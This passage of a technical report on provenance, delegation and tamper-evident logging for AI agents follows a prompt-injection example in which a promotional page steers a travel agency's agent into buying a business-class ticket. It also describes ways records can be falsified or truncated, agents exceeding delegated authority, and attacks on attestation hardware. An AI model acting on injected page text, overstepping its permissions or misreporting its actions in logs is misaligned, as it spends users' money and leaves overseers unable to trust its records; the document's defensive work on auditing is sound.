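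Signed limits also avoid much of the trust problem that defeated ARC. The airline compares the sale with limits that the agency can't loosen, so it has to trust only whoever signed them. It doesn't have to know whether the agency's agent is honest or summarizes well. This holds as long as the agents pass on the original signed limits. If each agent writes a new set, the airline has to apply the narrowing rule to every hand-off.

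As with mandates, the weak point is the first translation. If Ana had approved `"free_date_changes": true` by mistake, every program in the chain would have enforced that instead.

Before the sale, the airline could send the finished order back to the assistant's provider. The provider already has Ana's words and her limits, so the order could be checked against both without her words leaving the provider. A program would first compare the order with the limits, and then a language model, or Ana herself, would compare it with what she wrote.

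The model should see only Ana's request and the order. If it also read the messages in between, it might treat "flexible" as a fair summary and repeat the mistake. Even with this restriction, it should only raise an alarm and never override a limit.

The remedies catch different errors:

| Error | Original request | Structured limits | Final check against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's agent drops the refund condition | Caught if the airline's agent compares the texts | Caught by a program | Caught by a program |
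| The assistant puts the wrong condition in the limits, and Ana approves it | Caught if an agent compares her words with the limits | Missed | Caught if the model or Ana notices |
| The assistant pays €295 under a €300 limit for a seat that costs €120 elsewhere | Missed unless an agent looks up other prices | Missed | Missed unless the checker looks up other prices |

The final check covers the most errors, but it delays each purchase and works only if the airline waits for the answer. It also requires Ana's attention whenever the model raises an alarm. Limits take little effort to apply once she has approved them, so a service could check every order against them and reserve the final check for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket for €1,140.

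## Linking intent, delegation and action in a provenance graph

A signed chain can show the airline which agents handled Ana's request, and signed limits can show what those agents could buy. Neither records the promotional page that the agency's agent may have read while choosing a seat. To find out how "business class" got into the booking, an investigator also needs to know what each agent read and wrote. A single provenance graph can record who acted, for whom, with what information and with what result.

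### The W3C PROV model

The best-known model for provenance graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. According to Dublin Core, an organization that maintains standards for describing data, a W3C group collected use cases in 2009 and 2010. A working group then wrote the twelve PROV documents, which the W3C published on 30 April 2013.

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three types of thing. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message, a web page or a ticket. An activity, such as a search or a sale, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. This definition of "agent" is broader than the usual one in AI, so Ana, the travel agency and the agency's software would all be agents in PROV.

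Four relations connect them:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `used(activity, entity)` | The activity began to use the entity | The agency's search used the assistant's message |
| `wasGeneratedBy(entity, activity)` | The activity finished producing the entity | The sale produced the ticket |
| `wasAssociatedWith(activity, agent, plan)` | The agent had a role in the activity and may have followed a plan | The agency's agent ran the search |
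| `actedOnBehalfOf(delegate, responsible, activity)` | The delegate acted for another agent, which keeps some responsibility | The assistant acted for Ana |

A plan is a set of steps that an agent intends to take to reach a goal. Moreau and Missier don't restrict what a plan looks like, so a developer could record Ana's approved limits as one. The fit is imperfect because a plan describes what an agent intends to do, not what it is allowed to do. PROV has no relation for permission and no standard field for the scope of a delegation, so developers have to add their own.

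### The Lisbon ticket as a graph

Take the earlier case of prompt injection, in which Ana approved a ticket without further limits and a promotional page told the agency's agent to choose business class. Here is the booking in PROV's notation, with line numbers added:

```
 1  wasGeneratedBy(ticket, sell)
 2  used(sell, order)
 3  wasAssociatedWith(sell, airline_agent)
 4  actedOnBehalfOf(airline_agent, agency_agent, sell)

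 5  wasGeneratedBy(order, search)
 6  used(search, brief)
 7  used(search, promo_page)
 8  wasAssociatedWith(search, agency_agent)
 9  actedOnBehalfOf(agency_agent, assistant, search)

10  wasGeneratedBy(brief, write)
11  used(write, request)
12  wasAssociatedWith(write, assistant, approval)
13  actedOnBehalfOf(assistant, ana, write)
14  wasAttributedTo(request, ana)
```

The `request` is Ana's sentence, and the `approval` is the permission she gave. The `brief` is the assistant's message to the agency, and the `order` is what the agency's agent sent to the airline. The last line uses a fifth relation, which attributes an entity to an agent.

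### Searching backwards from the ticket

To trace an action in such a graph, an investigator searches backwards:

1. Start with the disputed result, here the ticket.
2. Find every statement that links it to something it came from or to someone who acted.
3. Do the same for each thing found, until nothing new turns up.

From the ticket, the search splits into a path of information and a path of authority:

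| Part of the booking | Path of information | Path of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | The sale produced the ticket from the order (1, 2) | The airline's agent made the sale for the agency's agent (3, 4) |
| Search | The search produced the order from the brief and the promotional page (5, 6, 7) | The agency's agent ran the search for the assistant (8, 9) |
| Brief | The assistant wrote the brief from Ana's request (10, 11, 14) | The assistant wrote it for Ana, under her approval (12, 13) |
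| Origins | Ana and the promotional page | Ana |

The path of authority leads only to Ana, who approved a ticket to Lisbon and got one, so an investigator who followed only that path would find nothing wrong. The path of information also leads to the promotional page, where it stops because nobody recorded who wrote it.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should check both paths before an agent acts. The path of authority determines what the agent may do, and the path of information determines whether the text that prompted the action should be allowed to trigger the use of that authority. Ana's approval covered a business-class ticket, but her cabin should not have been chosen on the basis of an advertisement. They also point out that the same service can appear on both paths. For example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and attackers can leave instructions in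 it.

### What the links do and don't establish

Line 7 shows only that the search used the promotional page, which may not have changed the order. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting session used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has a separate relation for derivation but doesn't specify how to determine that one thing derives from another.

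It is hard to work out whether a language model acted on its brief or on a page it read, because it may read both together. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, separates what influenced an action from what supports it. For instance, a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for it. The survey adds a "candidate" link where content flowed from a source to a claim but nobody has recorded that the source supports the claim. A long task may produce far too many candidate links to examine.

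A stronger test is to ask what would have happened otherwise. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm this way:

```
contribution = P(harm, given what happened)
             − P(harm, if the party's decisions are removed)
```

Suppose an investigator reran the agency's search 100 times with the page and 100 times without it, and the agent chose business class 70 times with the page and 5 times without it. The page's author would have a contribution of about 0.65. Hu and colleagues describe this quantity as a theoretical anchor, not something anyone observes directly. The graph doesn't contain it, but the investigator can use the graph to identify which input to remove. The rerun is possible only if someone has kept the same page and the same version of the model.

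Moreau and Missier define `actedOnBehalfOf` broadly enough to include a representative who volunteers, so line 13 doesn't prove that Ana asked for anything. Surapani and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the relation corresponds exactly to the delegation chain. Moreau and Missier also make the relation's activity field optional. If the assistant works for both Ana and Ben, and its developer leaves that field out, the search will lead from Ana's ticket to both of them.

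A delegation chain in PROV also doesn't specify how much responsibility each party has. In Moreau and Missier's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university, and all of them are responsible in some way.

Of the fourteen lines, the airline would write lines 1 to 4, the agency lines 5 to 9 and the assistant's provider the rest. PROV lets each company put its statements in a named "bundle" and record where the bundle itself came from. An investigator can then merge the bundles and still see that only the agency vouches for what its agent read.

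### The IETF audit architecture

PROV gives companies a way to write such statements, but it doesn't assign the job to anyone or tell companies how to find each other's records. The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the IETF draft from which the Lisbon example comes, covers both. The version of September 2026 proposes four types of record:

| Record type | What it captures | In Ana's case |
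|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, and conversations between agents | Her sentence and her approval |
| Action | An operation at the point where it took effect | The sale of the ticket |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, with its scope and constraints | The assistant's hand-off to the agency's agent |
| Authorization transition | A change in permissions, such as a grant, an approval, a revocation or an expiry | Her approval, and any later cancellation |

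PROV has no close counterpart to the authorization transition record. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat authorization as a state that changes over time, so an auditor who replays the transitions in order can work out what an agent was permitted to do at any moment. If Ana approved a booking in the morning and withdrew her approval at noon, the replay would show whether the agent still had permission when the sale went through.

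Three parties keep separate records: the user's side records the interactions, the agent records its actions and delegations, and the service records what reaches it. The service must record the request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. If the agency's agent claimed to have ordered an economy ticket, the airline's record could then contradict that claim.

An auditing service then puts the records into a standard form, signs them and stores them. The service should be independent of the agent, because an agent that records its own actions could later deny what the records show, leaving outsiders without proof. The draft also allows the agent's host to do the recording, which is simpler but makes collusion easier. Attestation and transparency logs, which protect records against forgery and later changes, can reduce that risk.

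Two identifiers connect the records. The trace identifier is the same throughout a task, and the parent identifier names the event that led to the current one. Ana's assistant would create a trace identifier and send it to the agency with the request. The agency would pass it to the airline, and all three would include it in their records. An investigator can later collect the records that share the trace identifier and use the parent identifiers to put them in order, so no central system has to monitor the booking.

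### Checking the draft's sample records

The draft includes sample records for a different task, in which agent-42 manages a calendar for user-123. All of them have the trace identifier trace-abc:

| Record | Time | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| act-456 | 10:00 | int-001 | agent-42 creates a calendar event for user-123, with permission to write to the calendar |
| del-789 | 10:01 | act-456 | agent-42 lets agent-sub-1 send email until 10:30 |
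| auth-001 | 10:02 | int-002 | user-123 approves a change from reading the calendar to reading and writing |

An auditor searching backwards from the calendar event would reach int-001, the interaction that prompted it. The draft has no sample interaction record, so the example doesn't show the user's words.

A bigger problem in the replay is that the agent wrote to the calendar at 10:00, but the user's permission didn't include writing until 10:02. In a real case, the agent might have exceeded its authority, the recorders' clocks might have disagreed, or an earlier grant might be missing. The email permission is also unexplained, because the samples show only a calendar permission for agent-42. Unless a record is missing, agent-42 broke the narrowing rule by passing the email permission on.

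The sample access token that accompanies the records identifies agent-42 in its `sub` field, although the draft reserves that field for the user when the user is a person. The token expires in May 2024, two years before the calendar event.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe the field names and encodings as placeholders, so these slips don't count against the design. The slips also show why the record types are useful, because a program could find every one by comparing times and permissions, without understanding the task.

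The samples track authority better than information. Each has one parent identifier, but the agency's order in the Lisbon case had two sources, the brief and the promotional page. An action record could show that the agent opened the page, and the trace identifier would tie that record to the booking, but the order couldn't be linked to both sources. An investigator would have to guess from the timing that the page mattered.

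The draft also excludes services that refuse to keep records, cases where all the operators collude, and the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether the model pursues what its user wants. When evidence about the software that produced a record is unavailable, the recorder can at least note that it is missing.

### What ordinary tracing tools leave out

Many companies already trace requests through their systems to find slow or broken parts. W3C Trace Context is a standard for passing trace and parent identifiers from one program to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz think it could be a basis for their design, but it would need additions for identity, delegation and authorization.

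OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardizes how programs record what they do. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define common names for the data developers record about agents. A span is a timed record of one operation, such as calling an agent or running a tool. A span for the assistant's call to the agency's agent might show that the call began at 10:04, took six seconds and used 1,900 tokens, the units of text that language models process.

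Every such span must identify the operation and the model provider. Developers should add the agent's name, identifier and version if they have them, but the conventions don't include fields for the principal, the delegation chain or the scope. Recording prompts and responses is opt-in, which protects privacy but means the span wouldn't contain Ana's word "cheap" by default.

| What an investigator wants to know | Trace Context | OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Audit architecture | PROV |
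|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which records belong together | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the records use the same identifiers |
| What ran, and when | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, though times are optional |
| For whom the agent acted | No | No | Yes | Yes, but optional |
| What the agent was permitted to do | No | No | Yes | Only with added fields |
| What information it used | No | Only if developers opt in to recording messages | Partly | Yes |

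A developer could add a custom field for the principal, but other companies' software wouldn't be set up to read it. The conventions may also still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

### PROV-AGENT and the 3D printer

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV with types for AI agents, the tools they run, their calls to models, and the prompts and responses. They built it for scientific work, including a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which an agent helps control a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the printer makes it. A physics model then simulates the options for the next layer, a program scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice influences the next, so one mistake can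 spread through a print, which may have thousands of layers.

The live link between the sensors and the simulation wasn't ready, so the team used a workflow that imitated the planned one. They demonstrated five kinds of query. For example, an engineer could trace a decision back to the sensor data or retrieve the prompt and response behind a surprising choice.

One query also searched forwards, from a faulty decision to everything it affected. A travel agency could use the same method after an attack, starting from the promotional page to find every customer whose booking might have been affected.

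The demonstration shows that the graph can express these questions. It is weaker evidence that the answers would be right, because Souza and colleagues didn't plant errors and count how many the searches found. They also didn't report how much the recording slowed the system.

PROV-AGENT has a more basic gap for tracing authority. Its model connects a person or organization to an entire research campaign, and the first implementation records only an identifier and a name for the agent. Tracing back from one of the printer's decisions leads to the sensor data and the experiment's settings, but not to the person who permitted it. This may be enough in a laboratory where everyone knows who is running the experiment, but it wouldn't be for a purchase that passes through three companies.

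### Systems that connect permission to each action

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to linking one person's signed permission to every resulting action. Its system, TokenProv, covers billing for language models, which is usually by the token. In the paper's example, a user permits at most two calls to a certain model to draft and check a summary. The agent's software might add a third call. A broker, which passes calls to the companies that run the models, might use a cheaper model than it bills for, or charge twice for the same call.

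With TokenProv, the user signs a permission that sets the limits, and every later record refers to it. Each call has its own identifier, and when one company passes a call to another, both sign the hand-off. The auditor checks that every accepted call matches exactly one charge. If the broker leaves a call off the bill, the model's provider can expose the omission by sending its signed copy of the hand-off directly to the auditor.

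When a check fails, TokenProv reports every party between the user and the model's provider that could have caused the failure, given the evidence, so it sometimes names more than one. A similar report on Ana's ticket might read "the assistant or the agency", which would be more honest than choosing one.

Across five models, TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of its own processing to each request. The system handled between 94.4% and 107.4% of the normal number of requests, so any slowdown was small. This is good evidence that linking permission to action can add little overhead. The auditor also rejected all 1,600 attacks in the tests, even though their signatures were valid. Billing is an easier case than shopping, however, because a program can count calls and tokens exactly, and nobody has to interpret a word like "cheap".

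Two other projects check the records for gaps. Besanson (2026) proposes in *SARC* that an auditor should be able to tell which rules applied to each recorded action, where the system checked them, and what it did with the result. In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task with different random starting values, SARC allowed no violations of its strict rules as long as its checks were exact. That test measured how well the system blocked bad purchases, so it is weaker evidence of whether the records would lead an investigator to the right person.

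The other project, *Agent libOS* (2026), records the path from a model's call through tools, decisions and human approvals to the final effect. It lists the evidence a complete path needs and marks what is missing. If the agency had recorded no permission for its agent's search, as in line 8 of the Lisbon graph, this kind of check could flag the gap, whereas plain PROV would accept the record. *Agent libOS* does not explain why a model acted. It also never treats the graph as permission for a new action, so an agent cannot use a record of past authority to claim more.

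Provenance graphs can also become very large. Surapani and colleagues note that a task with dozens of calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that is slow to search while an agent is waiting. They suggest keeping full provenance for risky actions and summaries for the rest. Large provenance records also quickly exceed the amount of text a language model can take in, according to *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025). Instead of reading the whole record, the model can turn a question such as "Where did business class come from?" into a query for a database to run.

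Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates a complete provenance chain, and few systems that report any protection against later changes to the record. They found works by following citations from fifteen starting works, so they may have missed relevant ones. A good test would plant known faults in bookings like Ana's and measure how often investigators traced them to the right source.

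### Why PROV did better in science

Scientists have adopted PROV widely and extended it for their own fields. Souza and colleagues list extensions for scientific workflows, machine learning and experiments that people adjust mid-run. For astronomy, the International Virtual Observatory Alliance proposed a model that uses the W3C's definition of provenance, and connected the model to the policy of publishing scientific data openly (IVOA, 2019).

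PROV seems much less common in everyday software. OpenTelemetry, for example, describes agents' work as spans, using its own vocabulary. Nobody appears to have measured PROV's use as researchers have measured DMARC's, so any explanation of why PROV is less common is partly guesswork.

The most likely reason is that the organization keeping the records is not always the one that benefits most from them. A laboratory that records provenance can find its own errors, repeat its experiments and meet publishers' requirements. A company that installs OpenTelemetry can find faults in its own systems. But if a travel agency records which web pages its AI agent read, the main beneficiaries are customers and airlines that may later have a complaint against the agency.

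Annotation adds work. In PROV-AGENT, a developer marks each tool with one line of code and wraps each model so that the software captures prompts and responses. This is easy for a laboratory with a few tools, but an agency may have hundreds, some from outside suppliers, and a single unmarked tool leaves a gap in the record. Recording at a point that every call must pass through, such as the connection between an agent and its tools, would take less work and leave fewer gaps.

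Optional fields make the gaps hard to see. Under PROV's rules, the airline could record only that the ticket came into existence at 10:06:

```
wasGeneratedBy(ticket, -, 2026-12-01T10:06:00)
```

This is valid PROV, but a backward search stops there, so the record can be nearly useless, as a valid DMARC record can. PROV's flexibility helps a historian who has only partial information about an old document. It suits a new purchase less well, because the airline's software can identify the order while filling it.

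Two extensions of PROV share relations such as `used` and `wasGeneratedBy`, so a simple backward search can cross from one to the other, but they may record the same fact differently. If the agency stores a price limit as a plan and the airline stores it in a field of its own, a program can't compare the two without a translation. The companies in a booking would have to agree on the few fields that matter most for disputes, including the principal, the permission, the previous step and the information used.

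Agents' records would therefore work better with a few required fields than with many optional ones. Airlines or card networks would probably have to require those fields, as the large mailbox providers did with DMARC, because the agency's record of the promotional page would mostly be evidence against the agency.

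## Protecting the records from later alteration

If a promotional page led the agency's agent to choose business class, the best evidence is in the agency's log. Once Ana complains, the agency has a reason to delete that entry, and it controls the computer that stores it. Several techniques can make such a change detectable, but how much they help depends on who wrote the record.

### Who writes the record

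An investigator may have several accounts of the booking. The agency's agent can describe what it did, but a language model writes that description and may omit or invent details. The agency's log usually comes from the harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. It is more reliable than the agent's description, though a programming error could leave gaps in it and the agency could edit it. The airline's log covers only what reached the airline. The airline has no reason to protect the agency, but it has an interest in keeping Ana's €1,140.

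For most agents, the only record of a run is the one the harness writes. *Hearsay* (2026) found this in all sixteen agent frameworks it examined. Careful reading is a poor way to detect tampering with such records. *Hearsay* also had language models and a human panel read the records of agents' runs. The readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs out of ten, but even the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made.

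### Hash chains

A hash function turns any data into a short code, its digital fingerprint. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ + entryᵢ)
```

Here is part of the agency's log for the booking, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
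|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant asks for refundable economy, at most €280 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agency's agent orders any cabin, at most €1,200 | 7c1e | b09a |
| 3 | Airline confirms business class, €1,140 | b09a | 52d7 |

If the agency changes entry 1 to "any cabin, at most €1,200" to make the assistant seem at fault, the entry's hash becomes, say, e83f. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so a program that recalculates the chain finds the mismatch. If the agency deletes entry 2 instead, entry 3 contains a hash that matches no remaining entry.

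The agency can get around this by cutting off entry 3, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, or by changing entry 1 and recalculating every later hash, which requires no secret. Signatures don't prevent such a rewrite if the agency holds the signing key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization system for agents, notes that a complete rewrite is detectable only if someone has stored the latest hash elsewhere. The system's chain covers fingerprints of the content rather than the stored content itself, so a company can later erase personal details without breaking the chain.

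### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, proposed a way to protect entries from someone who breaks into the computer later. The computer starts with a secret key, A₁, and gives a copy to a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute a code from the entry's hash, and then replaces the key:

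```
codeⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, hⱼ)
Aⱼ₊₁  = H(Aⱼ)
```

A MAC is a message authentication code, such as the HMAC function used in macaroons. After each entry, the computer erases the old key. An intruder who arrives after entry 3 finds only A₄ and can't compute A₃ from it, because nobody can run a hash function in reverse. If the intruder removes entry 3, they can't write a valid replacement or closing entry in its place. The trusted machine still has A₁, so it can recalculate every key and detect the gap.

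This is called forward security. Schneier and Kelsey point out that it can't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls what the computer writes. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, only reveal it. Preventing it takes something like a printer or a write-once disk. If the trusted machine is always reachable, sending it each entry immediately is simpler.

Forward security would protect the agency's log better against hackers than against the agency itself. The design assumes that the computer erases its keys, but an agency that planned to rewrite its log could keep a copy of A₁.

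Another idea in the same paper suits Ana's case better. Two computers occasionally exchange their latest hashes, and each writes the other's into its own log. If the agency sent b09a with its order and the airline logged it, the agency could no longer rewrite entries 1 and 2 without the airline's help. This needs no public infrastructure and adds only one short code to a message the agency already sends.

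### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for checking one booking among many. To connect an early entry to the latest hash, a reader has to process every entry in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until only one hash, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes L₁ to L₄:

```
L₁₂  = H(L₁ + L₂)
L₃₄  = H(L₃ + L₄)
root = H(L₁₂ + L₃₄)
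```

To prove that entry 3 is in the tree, the agency gives Ana the entry together with L₄ and L₁₂. Her software then:

1. hashes entry 3 to get L₃
2. combines L₃ with L₄ to get L₃₄
3. combines L₁₂ with L₃₄ and compares the result with a root she already trusts.

The proof contains two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. The proof doesn't show Ana any other customer's booking. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design by Crosby and Wallach that needed 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

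The proof is worth nothing if the agency can replace the root too, so someone else has to hold a copy. With that condition, the techniques compare as follows:

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | Forward-secure log | Merkle root held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or deleting an old entry | Detectable unless someone recalculates the later hashes | Detectable if the entry predates the break-in | Detectable if the root covers the entry |
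| Cutting off the newest entries | Missed | Detectable if they predate the break-in | Detectable if the root covers them |
| Showing two readers different histories | Missed | Missed for entries after the break-in | Detectable if both readers check against the same root |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested several of these attacks at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone caught 90% of edits and deletions, missing only those to the last entry. A Merkle tree caught those as well. Neither method revealed a second version of the log until the team also published the Merkle roots on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The edits in these tests left later hashes unchanged. If the later hashes had been recalculated to match, the chain alone would have missed far more.

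### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

A root can also be published outside a blockchain. Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, uses public logs to protect website certificates, the signed files that browsers use to check which key belongs to which site. If a company wrongly issues a certificate for airline.example to a fraudster, the airline can find it in the logs.

These logs are Merkle trees that only grow. Besides proving that an entry is present, a log can prove that it has kept its old entries. Suppose a log had four entries yesterday, with root R₄, and has six today:

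```
R₆ = H(R₄ + L₅₆)
```

A reader who saved R₄ needs only L₅₆ to confirm that today's log begins with yesterday's entries. But a dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to Ana and the other to the airline. Both logs would pass this check, so readers also have to compare roots with each other.

The IETF's Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust architecture (SCITT) extends the idea to signed statements about other things. The agency would sign a statement, such as the fingerprint of a booking record, and send it to a transparency service. The service would check the statement against its rules, add it to a log and return a receipt that anyone with the service's public key could verify.

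Two drafts apply this to agents. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) defines a format for recording agents' conversations and uses SCITT so that auditors can check the records later. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026) logs changes to an agent's identity, such as its creation and revocation. This log could help show whether the agency's agent had a valid identity on the day of the sale, but not what the agent bought.

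### Who wrote it, and when

A valid signature shows which key signed a record, but not when. In January the agency could write a new version of its order, date it 1 December and sign it with its real key. The record would really have come from the agency, but its date would be false.

A trusted timestamp closes this gap. The agency sends the record's hash to an outside authority, which signs the hash together with the current time, so the agency can't obtain a December timestamp for a record it first writes in January. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that seals the records of agents' runs and adds such a timestamp to its own signature. The paper traces linked hashing back to Haber and Stornetta, who used it for time-stamping.

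The timestamp shows only that the record existed by that time. The authority sees only a hash, so it doesn't vouch for the author or the content. An investigator needs both the signature and the timestamp to establish who wrote a record and when.

### Attestation under RATS

Even a signed and dated log is only as good as the software that wrote it. If the agency had modified its recorder to skip promotional pages, the log would pass every check so far. Attestation can show an outsider which software was running. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* defines the roles:

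1. The attester, here the agency's recorder, produces evidence about itself. Typically, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the recorder's code and settings and signs it.
2. A verifier checks that signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version's.
3. The relying party, perhaps Ana's bank, uses the verifier's result to decide whether to trust the recorder.

An early draft, IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2020), describes the evidence only as "believable information". The bank must still trust the chip maker, and someone must have examined the approved software.

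### TRACE

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, combines these techniques in one record for AI agents. OPAQUE, which sells secure computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, took over its governance on 25 August. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in about ten weeks, but this is weak evidence of use because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

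The sample record in AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the project's own description of the specification, has these main fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `subject` | An identifier for the agent, here a payment processor |
| `model` | The model's provider, name and version, and a fingerprint of its weights |
| `runtime` | The hardware platform and a measurement of the software |
| `policy` | A fingerprint of the rules, their version and whether the system enforced them |
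| `data_class` | How sensitive the data was |
| `tool_transcript` | A fingerprint of the tool calls and their number |
| `appraisal` | The verifier's verdict |
| `transparency` | The address of the record's entry in a public log |

The sample has no field for the person who authorized the action. It could connect Ana's ticket to an agent and a set of rules, but an investigator could trace the action to Ana only if the rules or another record identified her.

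The sample also shows why a record needs a date from an outside source. Its issue time, given as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the address of its log entry contains 23 June 2026. This is only a slip in an example, but a signature would protect the date from alteration even if the year were wrong.

TRACE gets its hardware proof from a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or change. Version 0.1 lists Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. The project's gateway checks an agent's tool calls and produces TRACE records. According to AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, the gateway supports the Intel and AMD systems and a simpler security chip called a TPM, and NVIDIA support is planned. The gateway can also run on any computer in a software mode, which produces signed records without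 hardware proof.

A record can be genuine even if the gateway let a forbidden call through. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs such calls without blocking them, so the agency could buy the €1,140 ticket against its own rules and still hold a valid record. The reader has to check the `policy` field.

*Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026), from OPAQUE, describes further limits. The evidence covers only the gateway, not the service beyond it, so it would show that the agency's agent called the airline's system but not what the airline did. It also doesn't prove that the rules were right. In July, work on placing each record in a transparency log was unfinished. *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* (Mboizi, 2026) adds that TRACE doesn't record a model's internal reasoning or prove that its decisions were correct, safe or legal.

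The sealed area's security also depends on attackers not having physical access to the machine. Siddique cites an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. If the agency runs the recorder on a server in its own office, it has both physical access and the strongest motive to alter the log. A log recorded on a cloud company's server would be stronger evidence.

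### What the protection costs

Hashing takes little time. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' main test, recording an entry with all their protections took a median of 47.6 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 for an ordinary log. The paper's abstract instead describes the full 48 microseconds as added time. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per entry. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the system was closing a batch and signing its root.

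*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that hash chaining took 93 times as long as adding items to a simple list in memory, but the system handled about 44,600 entries per second on one processor core. By comparison, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a system in which scanning content before an agent acts added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. None of these figures includes the overhead of running a recorder in sealed hardware.

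Publishing roots costs more, and the amount depends on where and how often they are published. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that publishing one root for every 100 entries costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-cost blockchain network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the system logged one entry per second, an intruder would have up to 100 seconds to change an entry before its root became public.

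### False and missing entries

Cryptography preserves an entry as it was written, even if it was false or incomplete. If the agency's software logs "economy" while ordering business class, a hash chain will preserve the false entry.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a similar point about omissions. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent sends emails a and b with approval and c without it, and leaves c out of its log. The log is then identical to that of an agent that sent only a and b. Anyone who reads only this log can't tell the two cases apart, so they can't confirm the claim. Signatures and hash chains don't change this, because they cover the same two entries in both cases.

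A record from an independent writer can distinguish the two cases. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the company's mail gateway delivered four. An auditor should compare such records in both directions, because an email that appears only at the gateway points to a gap in the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may never have gone out. Zhao also cites a test from *Hearsay* in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in harnesses' records. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

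The second record shows a discrepancy but may not show its cause. The fourth email could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao leaves it undecided. The company's claim is easier to disprove than to confirm, because one email that the agent certainly sent, with no matching entry in a complete log of approvals, is enough to disprove it, while confirming it requires evidence about every email.

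For Ana's booking, the natural second record is the airline's log, which the IETF audit architecture already calls for. If the agency also signed its order, the airline can produce the signed message, and the investigator doesn't have to take the airline's word for what the agency ordered. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) similarly proposes receipts that both the agent and a separate checking service sign. The paper assumes that nobody has compromised the keys of the agent's owner or the checking service. The second signature would add little, though, if one administrator controlled both the agent's key and the service's.

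The airline never saw the promotional page, however, so investigators can't use its log to check or replace the agency's record of the page. To get a second record of what the agent read, someone other than the agency would have to run a recorder between the agent and the web.

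## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Even if Ana's bank obtains trustworthy copies of every record of her booking, including what the agency's agent read, someone still has to work out which records explain the business-class ticket. Investigators of computer break-ins have long had the same problem, and they usually start from the damage and work backward.

### BackTracker

In 2003, King and Chen at the University of Michigan built BackTracker, a tool that automated this search on a Linux computer. It recorded events in which one thing affected another, such as a program starting a second program or writing a file. An administrator who found something wrong, such as an altered file, gave it to BackTracker as the "detection point". The tool then built a graph:

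1. Put the detection point in the graph, with the time by which the administrator knew it was wrong.
2. Read the log from the newest event to the oldest.
3. If an event affected something already in the graph, and did so before that thing's time limit, add the event's source.
4. Use the time of the event as the source's own limit.

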